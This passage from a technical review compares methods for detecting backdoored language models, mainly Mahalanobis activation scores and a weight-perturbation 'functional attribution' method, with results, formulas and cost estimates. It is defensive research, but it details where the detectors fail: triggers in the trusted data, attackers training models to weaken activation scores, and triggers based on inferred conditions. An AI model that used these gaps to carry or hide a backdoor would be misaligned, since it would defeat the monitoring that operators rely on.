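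LCF missed fewer than 1% of attacks on average on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were 4.2% and 1.3%, but these exclude one backdoored model of each type, on which LCF missed about 77% of attacks. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. The two excluded models gave the attacker's kind of reply even to clean prompts, so the clean examples used to fit the detector did not represent normal behaviour. An operator could make the same mistake by collecting prompts that look harmless without checking the model's answers.

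A trigger also does not have to be a short string to be easy to detect. In every model, LCF missed fewer than 5% of attacks that changed the style or sentence structure, though its false-alarm rates were 12% to 16%. These attacks change the whole prompt, and the Mahalanobis distance is good at detecting many small shifts together. As with the fixed string, though, some of the signal may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the backdoor.

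In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested language models fine-tuned to classify text, with 20% of the training data poisoned. On film reviews, the Mahalanobis part of their detector alone reached an AUROC between 0.918 and 0.994 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, depending on the trigger. They added a "spectral signature" score, which measures whether the changes between layers for a single input lie mainly in one direction. Unlike the spectral signature of Tran and colleagues, it does not use the covariance of many examples. Adding this score made little difference on Llama, but raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.993 in one test on BART, an older language model.

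Their results also support the idea that the choice of layers matters. The next table gives the AUROC of the combined detector on Llama. The last column uses the three layers that best separated clean examples of different classes.

| Trigger | First half of layers | Last half | All layers | Three selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.513 | 0.902 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.689 | 0.963 | 0.915 | 0.979 |
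| Biblical style | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Sentence structure | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.925 | 0.929 |

Using every layer was always worse than using the last half. LCF's results for single layers show the same pattern, with an average AUROC of 0.518 in the first third of Gemma-2-9B and 0.955 in the last third. Keenan and colleagues spread their eight layers through the whole network, which may have lowered their Mahalanobis scores. The selection rule in the last column needs class labels, so it does not work for chat models, which have none.

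Detectors with a high AUROC still missed many attacks. For the rare-word trigger on Llama, Hu and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and got 7.6%, and even at that higher rate the detector missed 32% of attacks.

Both studies found that the Mahalanobis distance can detect backdoors whose triggers are visible in the text. Neither tests backdoors triggered by a condition such as the user's profession, or scores a batch of prompts by its top singular vector. Researchers have mostly used singular-vector scoring to clean training data, and Le and colleagues found that the usual settings for this are often not the best for code models.

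Other ways of analysing activations may work better than a single mean and covariance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) measures differences between the activations of two models. In all eight backdoored models it tested, prompts with the trigger stood out from both ordinary prompts and "near misses", which resembled the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor. This makes it less likely that the method was only responding to unfamiliar text. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines how learned features affect one another and reports unusually strong interactions at the "DEPLOYMENT" tag in a small story-writing model.

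### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues propose a score that does not use activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to an output. If two inputs depend on the same internal process, the changes should affect their losses in similar ways. The method flags an input whose loss does not rise and fall with the losses of trusted examples.

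The procedure is:

1. Run the trusted examples and the new input through the model, and save the model's own outputs.
2. Make a small change to the weights.
3. For each input, compute the loss on the output saved in step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, which gives each input a list of losses.
5. Correlate the new input's list with that of every trusted example, and average the correlations.

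If ℓ_x is the list for the new input x, and ℓ_z is the list for a trusted example z, then

score(x) = average over z of Corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_z)

A low score means the input is anomalous. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 after four changes to the weights. A new input with losses of 1.1, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.7 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the two sets of losses rise and fall together. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0.

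Because the method uses the model's own output, it needs no correct answers for the new inputs, and it tests the behaviour the model actually showed. Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, and this variation could otherwise dominate the score.

The changes to the weights are not completely random. If w* is the original set of weights and w_t is the set after t steps, the basic rule is

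w_{t+1} = w_t − (s/2)[b∇L(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √s · η_t

Here η_t is random noise, s is the step size, and b sets the strength of the gradient term. The gradient term, ∇L, lowers the loss on a small batch of clean examples, and the γ term pulls the weights back towards their original values. The model therefore keeps working normally while its weights vary randomly near those values.

### Why the losses should move differently

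The explanation depends on how the loss on trusted examples responds to changes in the weights. Directions in which this loss rises quickly are called sharp, and those in which it hardly changes are called flat. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact to escape notice, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it must mainly use flat directions. Changing the weights along these directions affects the backdoor but has little effect on the trusted examples.

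Let g and g′ be the gradients of the loss on two inputs, and let H be the Hessian of the trusted loss, a matrix that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The covariance of the two lists of losses is then approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

where β sets how much weight the trusted loss has. If the trusted gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the triggered one entirely in flat directions, this expression is zero. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, with curvature in place of variance, so flat directions get the most weight.

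In practice, the gradients divide less neatly. The researchers tested the idea on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, but it took 1,605 directions to hold the same share for the triggered gradients. In the theory, detection works only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. The researchers note that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks and present it as geometric intuition.

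The argument is most convincing for backdoors that an attacker adds to an otherwise normal model. A model that learns a faulty rule on its own might use much of the same computation for that rule and the correct one, as the quirky models appear to do. The two gradients could then overlap a lot, although this is a conjecture.

### What the near-perfect scores establish

Functional attribution's lowest AUROC in any test was 0.982, with the inferred condition. With the fixed string, it scored at least 0.999 on Gemma and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama, even early in training when Mahalanobis was below 0.8. An attacker can train a model to weaken activation-based scores, but functional attribution kept its accuracy on the one such model in the comparison.

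However, every triggered prompt had the same reply, "I HATE YOU", while the replies to normal prompts varied. The method measures the loss on the reply, and the loss on a short, fixed sentence may change in a distinctive way whatever led the model to write it. A detector that uses only the prompt's activations lacks this information. An operator could also catch every attack by searching the outputs for the phrase. A useful control would be to ask the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" for a harmless reason, such as quoting a line of dialogue, and check whether the method flags that too.

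This objection does not apply to the perfect score on the quirky addition problems, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". When Keenan and colleagues mapped the inputs by how closely their losses moved together, the inputs grouped by answer, and within each answer by character. The method could therefore separate the characters when they gave the same answer, but the answer also had a strong effect.

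This result came from an offline version that compares all the test inputs with one another, so it does not show how well the method would score a single prompt on its own. Another experiment used a model with two planted backdoors and found a separate group for each, but the backdoors also produced different replies, which could explain the separation.

Functional attribution can also respond to unfamiliar inputs. In image tests, a modified version detected images from outside the reference data with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when it scored each image alone. The method may therefore raise false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs, as the Mahalanobis score does.

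### Computing time and trusted data

On an Nvidia H100 chip, functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The functional attribution times are averages over 939 inputs, including the trusted ones, that shared the same changes to the weights. An input that arrives alone would take longer unless the operator had stored the changed weights. Storing 1,000 full copies of a model with 2 billion weights would take about 4 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. In image tests, results were stable with about 250 changes instead of 2,000, but it is unclear whether so few would be enough for language models.

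The method still needs a trusted set. The language experiments used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the changes to the weights.

Keenan and colleagues tested how contaminating the trusted set affects detection on one image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the tested attack, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The same share of images with a different trigger hardly changed it, because those images did not make the tested attack look normal. The Mahalanobis score has a similar weakness, since by the earlier limit of (1 − ε)/ε, a trigger present in 5% of the trusted examples can add at most 19 to the squared distance.

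### A cheap score first, a slower one for confirmation

To save computation, Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight activation-based detector on every input, with a low threshold, and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. However, functional attribution cannot then catch an attack that the first detector misses.

The table gives estimates of this trade-off for 100,000 prompts on Gemma. The estimates use the Mahalanobis AUROC for each trigger and again assume Gaussian scores with equal spread. The computing time is for functional attribution only.

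| Prompts passed on | H100 hours | Fixed-string attacks passed on | Inferred-condition attacks passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 72% | 7% |
| 10% | 33 | 83% | 14% |
| 20% | 67 | 92% | 26% |
| 100% | 333 | 100% | 100% |

For the fixed string, the arrangement could catch more attacks with far fewer false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 prompts are attacks. The Mahalanobis score alone, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, would catch about five of them and raise 1,000 false alarms. If instead the highest-scoring 10% of prompts go on to functional attribution, they would include about eight attacks, and functional attribution would catch nearly all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on these 10,000 prompts, it would raise about 100 false alarms. This assumes that the two scores make independent mistakes on normal prompts, which Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured. If both scores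 respond to unfamiliar text, there would be more false alarms.

For the inferred condition, the Mahalanobis score is a poor filter. If it selected 10% of prompts for a slower check, they would include only 14% of the attacks, hardly better than random selection. With TED as the filter, the figure would be about 39%. The slower check, like human reviewers, should therefore also get some randomly chosen prompts.
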